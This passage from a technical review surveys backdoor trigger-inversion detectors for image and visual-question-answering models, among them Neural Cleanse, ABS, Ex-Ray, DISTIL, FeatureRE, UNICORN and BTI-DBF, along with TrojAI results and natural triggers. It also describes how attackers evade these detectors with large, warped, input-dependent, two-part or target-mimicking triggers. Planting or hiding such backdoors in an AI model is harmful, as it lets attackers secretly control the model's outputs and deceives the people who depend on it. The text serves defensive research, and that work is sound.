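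The triggers SmoothInv synthesized were not always as compact as the planted ones. On the TrojAI model, where the planted trigger was a green polygon, it produced a concentrated green region on the sign. On another model, where the planted trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel square in random colours, it produced small separate patches in some of the same colours, and their positions differed from picture to picture. Sun and Kolter suggest that this is because the attack had placed the square at random positions.

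The limit on strength is the same for every label, so size can't identify the target. SmoothInv instead checks whether a change computed for one picture also works on others. In all four models, only changes computed for the target label did. Sun and Kolter left detecting backdoored models to future work, so their experiments can't show what SmoothInv would return for a clean one.

In DISTIL, the diffusion-based search by Mirzaei and colleagues, each drawing step follows the gradient of log( f(t) / f(s) ), where f(t) and f(s) are the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the target and original classes. DISTIL also adds random noise to discourage patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. It keeps the finished picture as a trigger if the suspect model assigns it to the target class with high confidence, for example 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

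The program then scores the trigger on other pictures of class s:

score = average of [ f(t) − f(s) ].

If the model gives a picture of a stop sign stamped with the trigger a 90% probability of being "speed limit" and 5% of being "stop", the picture contributes the difference, 0.85, to the score for that pair of classes. DISTIL takes the highest score over all pairs and reports a backdoor if that score exceeds a threshold.

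Mirzaei and colleagues show examples in which the patterns from clean TrojAI models look noisy and have no coherent structure, even though the generator learned from ordinary pictures and might be expected to draw something recognizable for any model. For a CIFAR-10 model backdoored through poisoned data, the pattern clearly resembles the planted trigger. But the researchers chose these few examples and didn't measure coherence, and DISTIL doesn't use a pattern's appearance to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

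DISTIL isn't the best detector for every kind of trigger. K-Arm beat it on three of the six sets of TrojAI classifiers, which mostly contain patch-shaped triggers. On object detectors from an earlier TrojAI round, DISTIL's accuracy was only 63.7%, though the other methods tested did worse. That comparison didn't include ODSCAN, for which Cheng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.951 in the same round. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but ODSCAN was probably much better.

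### The circularity problem

The more strongly a search prefers certain shapes, the less a defender can learn from the shape of its result. For example, a program that searches only among solid squares will return a square for every label of every model, so a square result is no evidence of a backdoor.

The simple model from the previous section shows that a defender can still tell clean from backdoored models by trigger size when the search has to return one solid block. In the clean version, where each pixel adds between 0 and 0.1 units, the search needed about 225 scattered pixels to close the gap of 20. A solid block cannot include only the strongest pixels, so it adds an average of 0.05 per pixel and needs about 400 pixels, or 20 by 20. The clean model's trigger is now perfectly compact, but it is 25 times as large as a 4 by 4 square, which is more than enough in the backdoored version.

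If the program also fixes the block at 4 by 4, size can't distinguish the models either, so the only evidence left is the success rate. The best block changes nearly all labels in the backdoored model, but in the clean model it adds at most 1.6 of the 20 units and changes hardly any.

Penalties have the same effect to a lesser degree. Raising the weight on a shape penalty makes the synthesized trigger depend more on the penalty and less on the model. TABOR uses the function s both to guide the search and to score the trigger it finds, so triggers for harmless labels also come out smoother and score as more suspicious. This may be one reason it flagged extra labels in backdoored models.

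The outline of a synthesized trigger may be especially uninformative. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the shape of a polygon trigger had very little influence on how often it set off the backdoor. If a model reacts almost equally to a triangle and a pentagon, the search's built-in biases will largely determine which outline it produces. This doesn't apply to models that an attacker has trained to respond only to the exact patch.

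Deciding whether a model is backdoored therefore requires evidence besides shape. One option is the trigger's success rate on images not used in the search, which SmoothInv, ODSCAN and DISTIL all use in some form. However, adversarial patches can also succeed fairly often on clean models.

Alternatively, the defender can run the same search on models known to be clean. If those also give compact triggers, compactness is no reason to suspect the model being tested. Using labelled models raised Hu and colleagues' AUC from 0.63 to 0.92. But the models have to resemble the suspect one, and Cheng and colleagues point out that a defender can rarely collect many of them. In one TrojAI round, participants had 185 labelled object detectors, and the best method that classified detectors by their weights reached an AUC of only 0.694.

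Comparing labels within one model avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't by itself make the test accurate, even when every label goes through the same search with the same penalties. Hu and colleagues' 0.63 came from this kind of comparison.

### Can people read a synthesized trigger?

Guo and colleagues want to restore triggers accurately so that an analyst can examine them. This is realistic for a white square on a traffic sign, since TABOR recovered about two thirds of the square on average. For the logos on ImageNet pictures, it recovered about 13% of the planted area, and someone who had never seen the logo probably wouldn't recognize it from so small a part. When they used Neural Cleanse, they found that real and incorrect triggers were hard to tell apart because both contained dense groups of pixels.

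The claims that SmoothInv and DISTIL produce readable triggers rest mainly on examples shown next to the planted trigger, which makes a match much easier to see. Anyone who has seen the coloured square that Sun and Kolter planted will notice the same colours in SmoothInv's patches, but a defender who hasn't seen it would see only a few coloured specks.

A proper test needs readers who don't know what the trigger is. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) recruited knowledge workers as subjects for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, their study of tools that synthesize such patterns. But a defender doesn't know whether a model has a trigger at all, so a realistic test would also include patterns from clean models and count how often people see a trigger in them.

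## Compact triggers in clean models

Trigger inversion can return a small, solid trigger from a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes one from a downloaded clean ImageNet model. The trigger is a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that shows features of a junco, a small songbird, including its eyes and beak. With the patch stamped in the top left corner, the model labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. A small pattern that works like a trigger although nobody planted it is called a natural trigger.

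Some natural triggers work on pictures from many classes. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that makes another clean ImageNet model give the same label to 94% of 50,000 pictures. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture, while the planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6%. A defender judging by size and shape alone would find the clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one.

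Tao and colleagues searched 56 clean models and found at least one natural trigger in each, 315 in all. This total includes changes that no search for compact triggers would return, such as replacing half the picture or altering its style. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the 315, all small patches, and DualTanh, an earlier maskless search by Tao and other colleagues, found 65. Small patches alone were still a serious weakness. In each of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best patch worked on 76% to 96% of test pictures.

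### Where natural triggers come from

Some natural triggers resemble a real distinguishing feature of a class. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the trigger that Liu and colleagues obtained for "deer" looked like antlers, and in a clean ImageNet model the one for "jeans" looked like a pair of trousers. A model that has learned to detect antlers may classify an image of a frog as "deer" if someone pastes antlers onto it.

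A model can also learn a feature that merely accompanies a class in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows, which training pictures may always show on grass. They also imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone could then build a soccer field on a military base to make the model label the base a school.

The researchers looked for shortcuts of this kind in a model that sorts satellite images into about 60 types of place. For military facilities, the model's error rate on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its error rate at other times by 14 standard errors. They had picked the period with the largest difference, but a difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. A search for a small patch would not reveal this weakness, because the time of day affects the whole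 image.

Natural triggers can also arise because two classes are very similar. One clean TrojAI model had to distinguish two traffic signs that were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. Liu and colleagues scanned it with ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to pick likely target labels before it optimizes any triggers. ABS returned a small patch resembling the target sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. The shortcut argument behind Neural Cleanse assumes that only a backdoor makes a label easy to reach, but this clean model had a label that was just as easy to reach.

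Tao and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the model's design. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models of different designs, then tried them on five others. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of pictures, where random guessing would give 10%. The weakest trigger, which changed the style of the whole picture, worked on about half of the pictures in some models. These results make it unlikely that the triggers depend on quirks of a single design, though models trained on different pictures of the same classes would be a stronger test.

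### Why TrojAI's second round had so many

The models in TrojAI's second round classified artificial traffic signs, each a plain coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, and some of the signs looked very similar. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

The organizers had not used adversarial training in that round. Adversarial training computes small changes to pictures that fool the model, then trains the model to classify the changed pictures correctly. A model trained without it can rely on any small detail that separates two signs, so a patch that imitates or disturbs that detail may be enough to change the label. Adversarial training moves the classes further apart by training the model to give the same label when such details change a little. The organizers introduced it in the third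 round to suppress natural triggers.

The wide range of planted trigger sizes added to the difficulty. The polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that accepted only small triggers would miss many backdoors. When Liu and colleagues raised the size limit in ABS to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not solve it. For triggers of the same size, ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2, but it still flagged 208 of 504 clean models when triggers were limited to 1,600 pixels. Tao and colleagues point out that adversarial training normally guards against changes too faint to see, while a trigger can change its pixels completely.

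In round 4, ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models, even with triggers limited to 1,200 pixels. The organizers had cut the number of clean pictures from 10–20 to 2–5, and a pattern can easily work on so few pictures by luck. Many of these triggers would probably fail on new pictures. Unlike the patch with the junco's beak, they reflect the search more than the model.

### Comparing a trigger with the real difference between classes

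Liu and colleagues developed Ex-Ray, which filters the triggers that another scanner finds. It checks whether a trigger uses the same features that separate the two classes in ordinary pictures. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses in their pictures turns Alex into Brian and Brian into Alex. A trigger that turns Alex into Brian by changing the nose imitates a real difference between them, unlike a white square on the forehead that has the same effect.

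Ex-Ray makes this comparison among the model's neurons, since a nose can appear anywhere in a picture. The version in Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, works as follows. It splits the model at one of its later layers. Write g(x) for the values of the neurons in that layer on picture x, and h for the rest of the model, which turns those values into a label. Take a picture v of the original class V and a picture t of the target class T. The program looks for a set of weights M, one between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that

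h( M·g(v) + (1 − M)·g(t) ) = V and h( (1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t) ) = T.

A weight of 1 exchanges a neuron's value between the two pictures, a weight of 0 leaves it alone, and a weight of 0.5 mixes the two values equally. The conditions require the exchange to give each picture the other's label. The program starts with every weight at 1, which guarantees this because everything is exchanged. It then reduces the sum of the weights while keeping the labels swapped, much as Neural Cleanse shrinks a mask. It uses many random pairs of pictures so that the result describes the two classes rather than two particular pictures.

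The program runs this search twice. The first run compares ordinary pictures of V and T and gives the weights M₁, which describe the real difference between the classes. The second compares pictures of V with the same pictures after stamping, which gives M₂, the neurons that the trigger uses. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × min( ΣM₁, ΣM₂ ).

The left-hand side measures how much the two sets of weights have in common. It has to exceed 80% of the smaller set.

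Suppose the layer in the Alex and Brian example has four neurons, one each for noses, eyes, mouths and white squares. Real neurons rarely each respond to a single feature, and the weights below are invented. Alex's and Brian's mouths differ slightly, so the real difference includes half of the mouth neuron.

| Neuron | Real difference, M₁ | M₂ for a nose-like trigger | M₂ for a white square |
|---|---|---|---|
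| Nose | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| White square | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| In common with M₁ | | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The nose-like trigger shares 1.1 with the real difference, above the threshold of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. The white square shares only 0.1, below its threshold of 0.88, so Ex-Ray classifies it as planted.

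The search can select different neurons in the two runs even when the trigger is natural. Ex-Ray therefore also tests whether each set of weights works in place of the other. If M₁ swaps the labels of stamped and unstamped pictures, and M₂ swaps the labels of the two classes, each on more than 80% of pictures, Ex-Ray again treats the trigger as natural. It classifies the model as clean only if all its triggers are natural.

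The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide what marks a picture as belonging to its own class without adding anything from the target class. When Liu and colleagues required only the change from V to T, a natural trigger in one clean model shared only one neuron with the real difference between the classes. When they required both directions, the two sets of neurons overlapped substantially.

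A simpler method would measure the distance inside the model between stamped pictures and real pictures of the target class. This can mislead because it counts every neuron, including the many that don't help tell the two classes apart. A natural trigger carries features of the target class, so it should give a smaller distance than a backdoor trigger. In an example from Liu and colleagues, however, the distance was 0.74 for the clean model with the two octagons and 0.59 for a backdoored model.

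### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to several scanners. The table gives results for round 2, on 552 clean models and 276 models backdoored with polygon triggers. The third scanner is a trigger search by SRI International, one of the teams in the programme.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged, without → with Ex-Ray | Backdoored models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
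| ABS | 218 → 19 | 254 → 198 | 71.0% → 88.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 332 → 73 | 180 → 127 | 48.3% → 73.2% |
| SRI's trigger search | 272 → 97 | 164 → 112 | 53.6% → 68.5% |

Adding Ex-Ray sharply reduced false alarms in all three cases, by 91% for ABS, but it also increased the number of missed backdoors. ABS missed 22 on its own and 78 with Ex-Ray.

The accuracy figures may overstate how good this trade-off is. Two thirds of the models were clean, so calling every model clean would have been right 66.7% of the time. SRI's search with Ex-Ray barely beats that. The improvement is clearer in the shares of backdoored and clean models flagged. Neural Cleanse alone flagged 65% of the backdoored models and 60% of the clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a backdoor. With Ex-Ray, it flagged 46% of the backdoored models and 13% of the clean ones.

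Ex-Ray added much less to SRI's complete detector, raising its accuracy from 85.8% to 88.2% on 304 other models from the round. That detector already included a classifier trained on labelled models, which had presumably learned to discount many natural triggers without Ex-Ray.

The organizers also ran ABS on test models without revealing which ones were backdoored. Adding Ex-Ray and tuning the combination on the training models raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. These results are more convincing than those in the table because Liu and colleagues couldn't tune anything on the test models.

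### When Ex-Ray gets it wrong

Ex-Ray can miss a backdoor if the planted trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the original and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. The trigger used many of the neurons that distinguish the borders, so Ex-Ray classified the model as clean.

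It can also raise a false alarm when two classes are nearly identical. One clean model had two classes of signs that looked alike, even in their symbols, and almost any small disturbance could make the model mistake one for the other. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble either sign, so it had little in common with the real difference between them.

An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could choose a trigger that imitates the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with "dog" as the target label. They used pieces of dog pictures in four sizes as triggers and trained ten backdoored models for each size.

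| Trigger size in pixels | Backdoored models detected | Success of the same patch on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 of 10 | 39% |
| 120 | 10 of 10 | 56% |
| 160 | 8 of 10 | 63% |
| 200 | 5 of 10 | 70% |

Ex-Ray flagged 10% of clean models throughout. Liu and colleagues don't consider the largest patch a meaningful attack, since it works on most pictures even without a backdoor. This is reasonable, but an attacker who needs the patch to work nearly every time would still gain something from planting a backdoor.

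The attacker can instead train the model so that stamped pictures produce internal values similar to those of real pictures of the target class. In the 2021 version's test of this attack, Ex-Ray still detected the backdoored model, but only with more false alarms. As the attack grew stronger, the share of clean models flagged rose from none to 65%, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice. With a milder attack, accuracy fell only to 88%, but Ex-Ray still flagged 20% of the clean models.

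### Natural triggers in TrojAI's clean models

The TrojAI test team wanted to know whether natural triggers were distorting the programme's results. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. To find candidates, the team took each competitor's best detector in a round and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models.

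Round 2 produced only two candidates among 72 clean test models, despite its reputation for natural triggers. The best detectors may have been filtering out natural triggers by then, or different detectors may have misclassified different models. Either way, the count measures how often detectors make the same mistake, not how many models have natural triggers.

The team then checked whether the candidates had anything in common by comparing them, on each training setting, with 10,000 random groups of the same number of clean models. The setting that stood out in rounds 4 and 5 was adversarial training, which had generally been stronger for the candidates than for other clean models.

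Round 2 would suggest the reverse, since the problem there was supposed to be a lack of adversarial training. The two findings may not conflict, because a detector can misjudge a clean model for reasons other than a natural trigger. Strong adversarial training changes how a model reacts to disturbances in general, and a detector tuned to other models may mistake this change for a backdoor. However, many clean models with equally strong adversarial training were classified correctly, and Reese and colleagues say that establishing a cause would take further work.

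A more direct test used models from round 11, the last round with image classifiers. The team optimized patches of three sizes on clean and backdoored models, placing them either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the polygons the organizers had planted. Each search applied the effects used to make the training pictures, such as rain and fog, so that a patch had to work under realistic conditions. The team ran every search five times from different random starts.

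Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, because a large optimized patch in the corner effectively becomes the main sign in the picture. Success fell as the patches shrank, and small patches in the corner typically worked on fewer than 20% of pictures. For most sizes and positions, the results were similar for both kinds of model.

Clean and backdoored models differed most clearly with small patches on the sign. Some patches worked on more than 80% of pictures, but only in backdoored models, and most of these reproduced the planted trigger. When the organizers had planted a trigger for the original sign, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as that trigger, and most also looked like it. Once the team excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results again.

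The content of a patch also mattered. Plain black patches and random noise of any size had no effect in the corner. On the sign, black patches sometimes worked, probably in part because they covered something important, but optimized patches always worked better.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which the organizers designed to work almost every time. They see no sign that natural vulnerabilities interfered with the programme's scores. This seems right for round 11, but it may not hold for other models. Only one of the round's 108 clean models was a candidate, and the organizers used adversarial training at varying strengths. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ordinary ImageNet model worked on 94% of pictures, so a defender can't assume that every trigger with a success rate above 80% is planted.

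### Tampering and vulnerability

The comparisons above count every flagged clean model as an error. That is correct if the defender wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. If the defender instead wants to know whether a small pattern can mislead the model, a flag based on the patch with the junco's beak is not an error, because that patch can mislead it.

Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed change makes it give the target label to most inputs of some class, and people would still classify the changed inputs correctly. The definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose, just as a flaw in a program is a security risk whether a programmer put it there on purpose or by mistake. They argue that natural and planted backdoors "can be equally exploited".

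A natural trigger can be exploited too, but an attacker first has to find it, which normally requires access to the model or a similar one. An attacker who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, could choose one that is easy to print on a sticker, and can expect it to work on almost every picture. That attacker may also have planted other backdoors that the search didn't find, which a natural trigger gives no reason to suspect.

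Sun and Agarwal (2020) conclude in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that planting a backdoor exposes a classifier to anyone who has access to it, not only the attacker. They describe a way to construct several working triggers for a backdoored classifier without knowing the original one or seeing the training data. Although tampering usually creates a vulnerability, a classifier can be vulnerable without having been tampered with.

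What a defender should do about a compact trigger also depends on its cause. Liu and colleagues argue that a user should reject a model with a planted backdoor as malicious, but can keep using one with natural triggers if they allow for its weaknesses. They also found natural triggers harder to remove. They retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers found in them, then searched again. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy.

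That comparison is small. Retraining can also weaken natural triggers. Tao and colleagues repeatedly retrained a clean model on freshly computed patches, which cut the success rate of the best patch from 95% to 27%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by two percentage points.

The small patch that makes the clean model mistake one blue octagon for another does not prove that the supplier sabotaged the model, but an engineer deciding whether a car can rely on the model still needs to take it into account. Ex-Ray helps an investigator look for sabotage, but an engineer who used it as a filter would discard this result. The engineer should instead measure how often the patch works on new pictures and test whether it still works on a real sign.

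Published false alarm rates are mostly useful to the investigator, because researchers usually label a test model by whether they planted a backdoor in it. ABS flagged 218 clean models in round 2, and all of those flags therefore count as mistakes. For the engineer, a flag is a correct warning if the patch works on new pictures. Wang and colleagues took a similar view of the harmless face labels that Neural Cleanse had flagged.

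## Backdoors that leave no compact trigger to find

Trigger inversion can also fail in the other direction. The search returns large or scattered patterns for every label, nothing stands out, and yet the model has a backdoor. This can happen in three ways:

- No small, fixed pattern sets off the backdoor, so there is nothing compact to find.
- A small pattern exists, but the search runs on the wrong inputs or covers only part of what the trigger requires.
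- A small pattern exists and the search is set up correctly, but it ends somewhere else.

The results look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, repeating the search from a new random start can help only in the last case. A small trigger made of scattered pixels is a milder problem, since a detector can still identify it by its norm.

### Triggers too large to stand out

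Wang and colleagues tested how large a planted trigger could get before Neural Cleanse missed it. They planted white squares in their traffic-sign model, from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the picture. The synthesized trigger grew with the planted one. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, the target label's norm could no longer be told apart from those of the ordinary labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold.

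The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect varies from model to model. It found triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube Face model, but only up to 18% in the handwritten-digit model. Wang and colleagues say the limit depends mainly on the size of the triggers synthesized for ordinary labels. A 200-pixel trigger stands out if every ordinary label needs 400 pixels, but not if each needs 220. The researchers expect ordinary labels to need larger triggers in models with more labels. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the traffic-sign model has more than four times as many labels as the digit model and almost the same limit.

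A white square covering a fifth of a road sign is easy to see. Wang and colleagues point out that people spot larger triggers more easily, but they leave open whether an attacker could make a large trigger less obvious. Several later attacks do so by changing the whole picture slightly.

### Triggers that change the whole picture

*UNICORN* covers several attacks of this kind. A blended trigger mixes the picture with another image, such as a cartoon cat. If the mixture is 15% cat, the mask is 0.15 at every pixel, so its norm on a 32 by 32 pixel picture is 154, almost ten times that of the 4 by 4 square. The stamping formula can still describe this trigger exactly.

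A filter trigger recolours the picture, as Instagram filters do. A filter that halves the brightness of every pixel corresponds to a black pattern and a mask of 0.5 everywhere, which has a norm of 512. Most filters change red, green and blue by different amounts, but the formula has only one mask value per pixel for all three colours, so it can only approximate these filters.

A warped trigger slightly stretches and bends the picture. The changes appear mostly along the outlines of objects, so they differ from one picture to the next. A quantized trigger reduces the number of colour levels. *UNICORN* uses 32 levels per colour instead of the usual 256, which moves most values by only a few units. The size and direction of each change depend on the original value.

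With input-dependent triggers, the attacker trains a network that generates a different trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image may not work on another, so there is no single pattern for the search to recover.

Older detectors miss many backdoors that have no compact trigger. In *UNICORN*'s tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 19 of 20 models with a small yellow patch as the trigger, but only 8 of 20 with a warped trigger and 2 of 20 with a filter. K-Arm flagged all 20 of the patch models and none of the filter models.

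In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model backdoored with a warped trigger and got a pattern so large that it could have been a natural feature of the target class. Every working model has triggers of that size, so the pattern is no evidence of a backdoor.

### Triggers that work only on some inputs

A search that stamps each candidate trigger on pictures of all 43 types of sign and requires a 99% success rate can't find a white square that works only on stop signs. It returns a large trigger that looks like one from a clean model.

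Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of classes separately and looking for outliers among the pairs. This worked on a digit model with a backdoor for one of its 90 pairs. But the number of searches grows quickly with the number of classes. At the speed of their full search of the face model, searching all of its pairs would take about nine months. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could save most of this time, but they didn't test one. Searching more pairs also increases the chance of encountering two nearly identical classes, like the blue octagons that caused a false alarm in TrojAI.

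An attacker can also give one label several triggers. Unlike separate triggers for many labels, this doesn't defeat the outlier test, since any one of the triggers makes the label stand out. But a defender who repairs the model only once may leave other triggers working. Wang and colleagues gave the traffic-sign model nine triggers, a white square in each corner, on each edge and in the centre, and each worked on more than 90% of pictures. One search found only one of the squares. After three rounds of searching and retraining, none worked on more than 5% of pictures. A defender wouldn't know how many triggers there were, and would have to continue until no label stood out.

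### Two-part triggers across image and text

When a model takes more than one kind of input, an attacker can split the trigger between them. For example, a visual question answering model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What colour is the bus?", and picks an answer. An attacker can make the backdoor respond only when the photograph contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. A search for either the patch or the word alone fails because neither activates the backdoor without the other.

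Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, search for both parts of the trigger together. This is hard because the models they studied process a photograph in two stages. An object detector first selects regions and describes each with a list of numbers, and another network then combines these numbers with the question. If the detector selects no region containing the patch, changing the patch has no effect on the answer, so there is no gradient to follow. Forcing the detector to select the right region didn't help, perhaps because the patch starts out as random colours and the detector preserves nothing meaningful from it.

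TIJO therefore leaves the pixels alone and works with the numbers that the detector passes on. Write D(x) for these numbers, q for the question, w for a trigger word and v for a change to the numbers. For each possible answer y, the search minimizes the average of

ℓ( y, f( q + w, D(x) + v ) )

over a few clean examples, adding v to every region. It can adjust v in small steps, but there is nothing halfway between two words. After each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate how much every word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and switches to the best one.

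The defender repeats this for every answer and keeps the lowest loss. In a clean model, the loss should stay fairly high for all answers. The defender then uses a small classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, to decide whether the lowest loss is suspicious. On models with two-part triggers, Sur and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92, compared with about 0.6 for methods that search only one kind of input. Like Hu and colleagues' method, TIJO needs labelled models. It can also turn v back into a visible patch by searching for pixels that make the detector produce similar numbers, but it doesn't use the patch to decide whether a model is backdoored.

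### Searches that end in the wrong place

A search with the right inputs can still miss a small trigger if the search gets stuck or the backdoor responds only to the exact pattern. Cheng and colleagues note that the inputs affected by a backdoor may form small, isolated regions, while the search starts from clean images. Attackers can also train models to resist this kind of search, and in theory backdoors can exist that no efficient test can find.

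### FeatureRE: one fixed response inside the model

A backdoored model must give the same answer for every picture that carries the trigger, no matter how the trigger changes the picture. Several detectors therefore look for what these pictures have in common in feature space (the values of the neurons in an intermediate layer).

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Three clean pictures give the values (2, 9, 0), (7, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 0). After warping, the same pictures give (2, 8, 6), (7, 2, 6) and (5, 4, 6). The warping changes different pixels in each picture, but the third neuron's value is 6 every time. If we plot the three values as coordinates, the warped pictures all lie on the plane where the third coordinate is 6.

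In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 models backdoored by six different attacks. They found that the neurons most important to the backdoor had similar values for most stamped pictures, but not for clean ones. They call the flat region containing the stamped pictures' values a hyperplane, and their detector, FeatureRE, searches for one.

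As with Ex-Ray, write g(x) for the values of the neurons on picture x, and h for the rest of the model. FeatureRE looks for a mask M over the neurons and a set of values T that minimize

ℓ( yₜ, h( (1 − M)·g(x) + M·T ) ).

This is the stamping formula applied to neurons instead of pixels. In the example, M would select the third neuron and T would set it to 6.

By itself, this search would be far too easy. A clean model also has neuron values that lead to each label, and nothing requires that any real picture could produce the values in T. FeatureRE therefore trains a network F that redraws whole pictures, and takes T from the average of g(F(x)). Three limits apply:

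- The redrawn picture F(x) has to stay close to the original.
- The selected neurons must have nearly the same values for all redrawn pictures.
- The mask may cover only a small part of the layer, 5% by default.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if setting the selected neurons to T makes the model assign the tested label to more than 80% of pictures. It doesn't compare labels with each other.

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack. Its accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters, 93% for warped triggers and 95% for input-dependent ones. K-Arm scored 100% on patches but only 50%, 73% and 55% on the other three, where guessing would give 50%. FeatureRE averaged 93% across all their tasks, but its accuracy was 65% on models trained to evade it.

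### UNICORN: a space in which the trigger is fixed again

*UNICORN* keeps the mask and pattern but first translates the picture into a different form:

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ )

The function φ translates a picture from pixels into another representation, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back into pixels. For example, a filter that turns every picture grey changes the red, green and blue values by amounts that differ from pixel to pixel. But if we describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness, the filter sets the saturation to zero everywhere. With the right φ, a trigger that varies from picture to picture becomes a fixed pattern.

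The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger calls for, so two networks learn φ and φ⁻¹ during the search. They minimize the usual classification loss under four conditions:

- Translating a picture and translating it back has to return nearly the same picture.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the translated picture.
- The stamped picture has to look similar to the original.
- The neurons that respond to the trigger must force the tested label even when the program takes the other neurons' values from a different picture.

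Across eight attacks, the synthesized triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of pictures the search hadn't used. Without the condition on the neurons, the average in one set of models fell from 94% to 65%. But the condition isn't enough without the translation. Adding just the condition to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy on models with a filter trigger only from 52.5% to 55%. *UNICORN* reached 97.5% on filters, 92.5% on warped triggers and 95% on patches, but took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

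### BTI-DBF: finding the harmless features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both look for the backdoor's features without having seen a single stamped picture. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start with what the defender does have, which is clean pictures. Their method, BTI-DBF, finds the neurons that the model needs for its ordinary work and treats the rest as suspect. It looks for the mask M that minimizes

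ℓ( y, h( M·g(x) ) ) − ℓ( y, h( (1 − M)·g(x) ) ),

where y is the picture's true label. The result is low when the selected neurons are enough for a correct answer and the remaining ones lead to a wrong answer.

The program then trains a generator G to redraw pictures, minimizing

‖M·( g(x) − g(G(x)) )‖ − ‖(1 − M)·( g(x) − g(G(x)) )‖

while keeping G(x) close to x. The generator thus learns to leave the ordinary neurons alone and disturb the suspect ones as much as it can. If those neurons belong to a backdoor, the model should give most of the redrawn pictures the target label.

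Neither step uses a target label, so the defender runs the procedure once instead of once per label. On CIFAR-10 it took about a minute, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

Xu and colleagues measured how often different methods identified the right target label in 50 trials per attack. With ten labels, random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
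|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warped | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Quantized | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's results are surprisingly poor, given its accuracy of over 90% on warped and input-dependent triggers in its own tests. The two measures differ, since a detector can correctly flag a model while identifying the wrong target label, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. All the models in this comparison had backdoors, so it doesn't show how often BTI-DBF would report a target label in a clean model.

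### BAN: better on new triggers, worse on old ones

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that detectors designed for elaborate triggers do worse on simple ones. The original BTI-DBF detected all 20 models with quantized triggers and 19 of 20 with input-dependent ones, but only 5 of 20 with an ordinary patch and none with a blended trigger.

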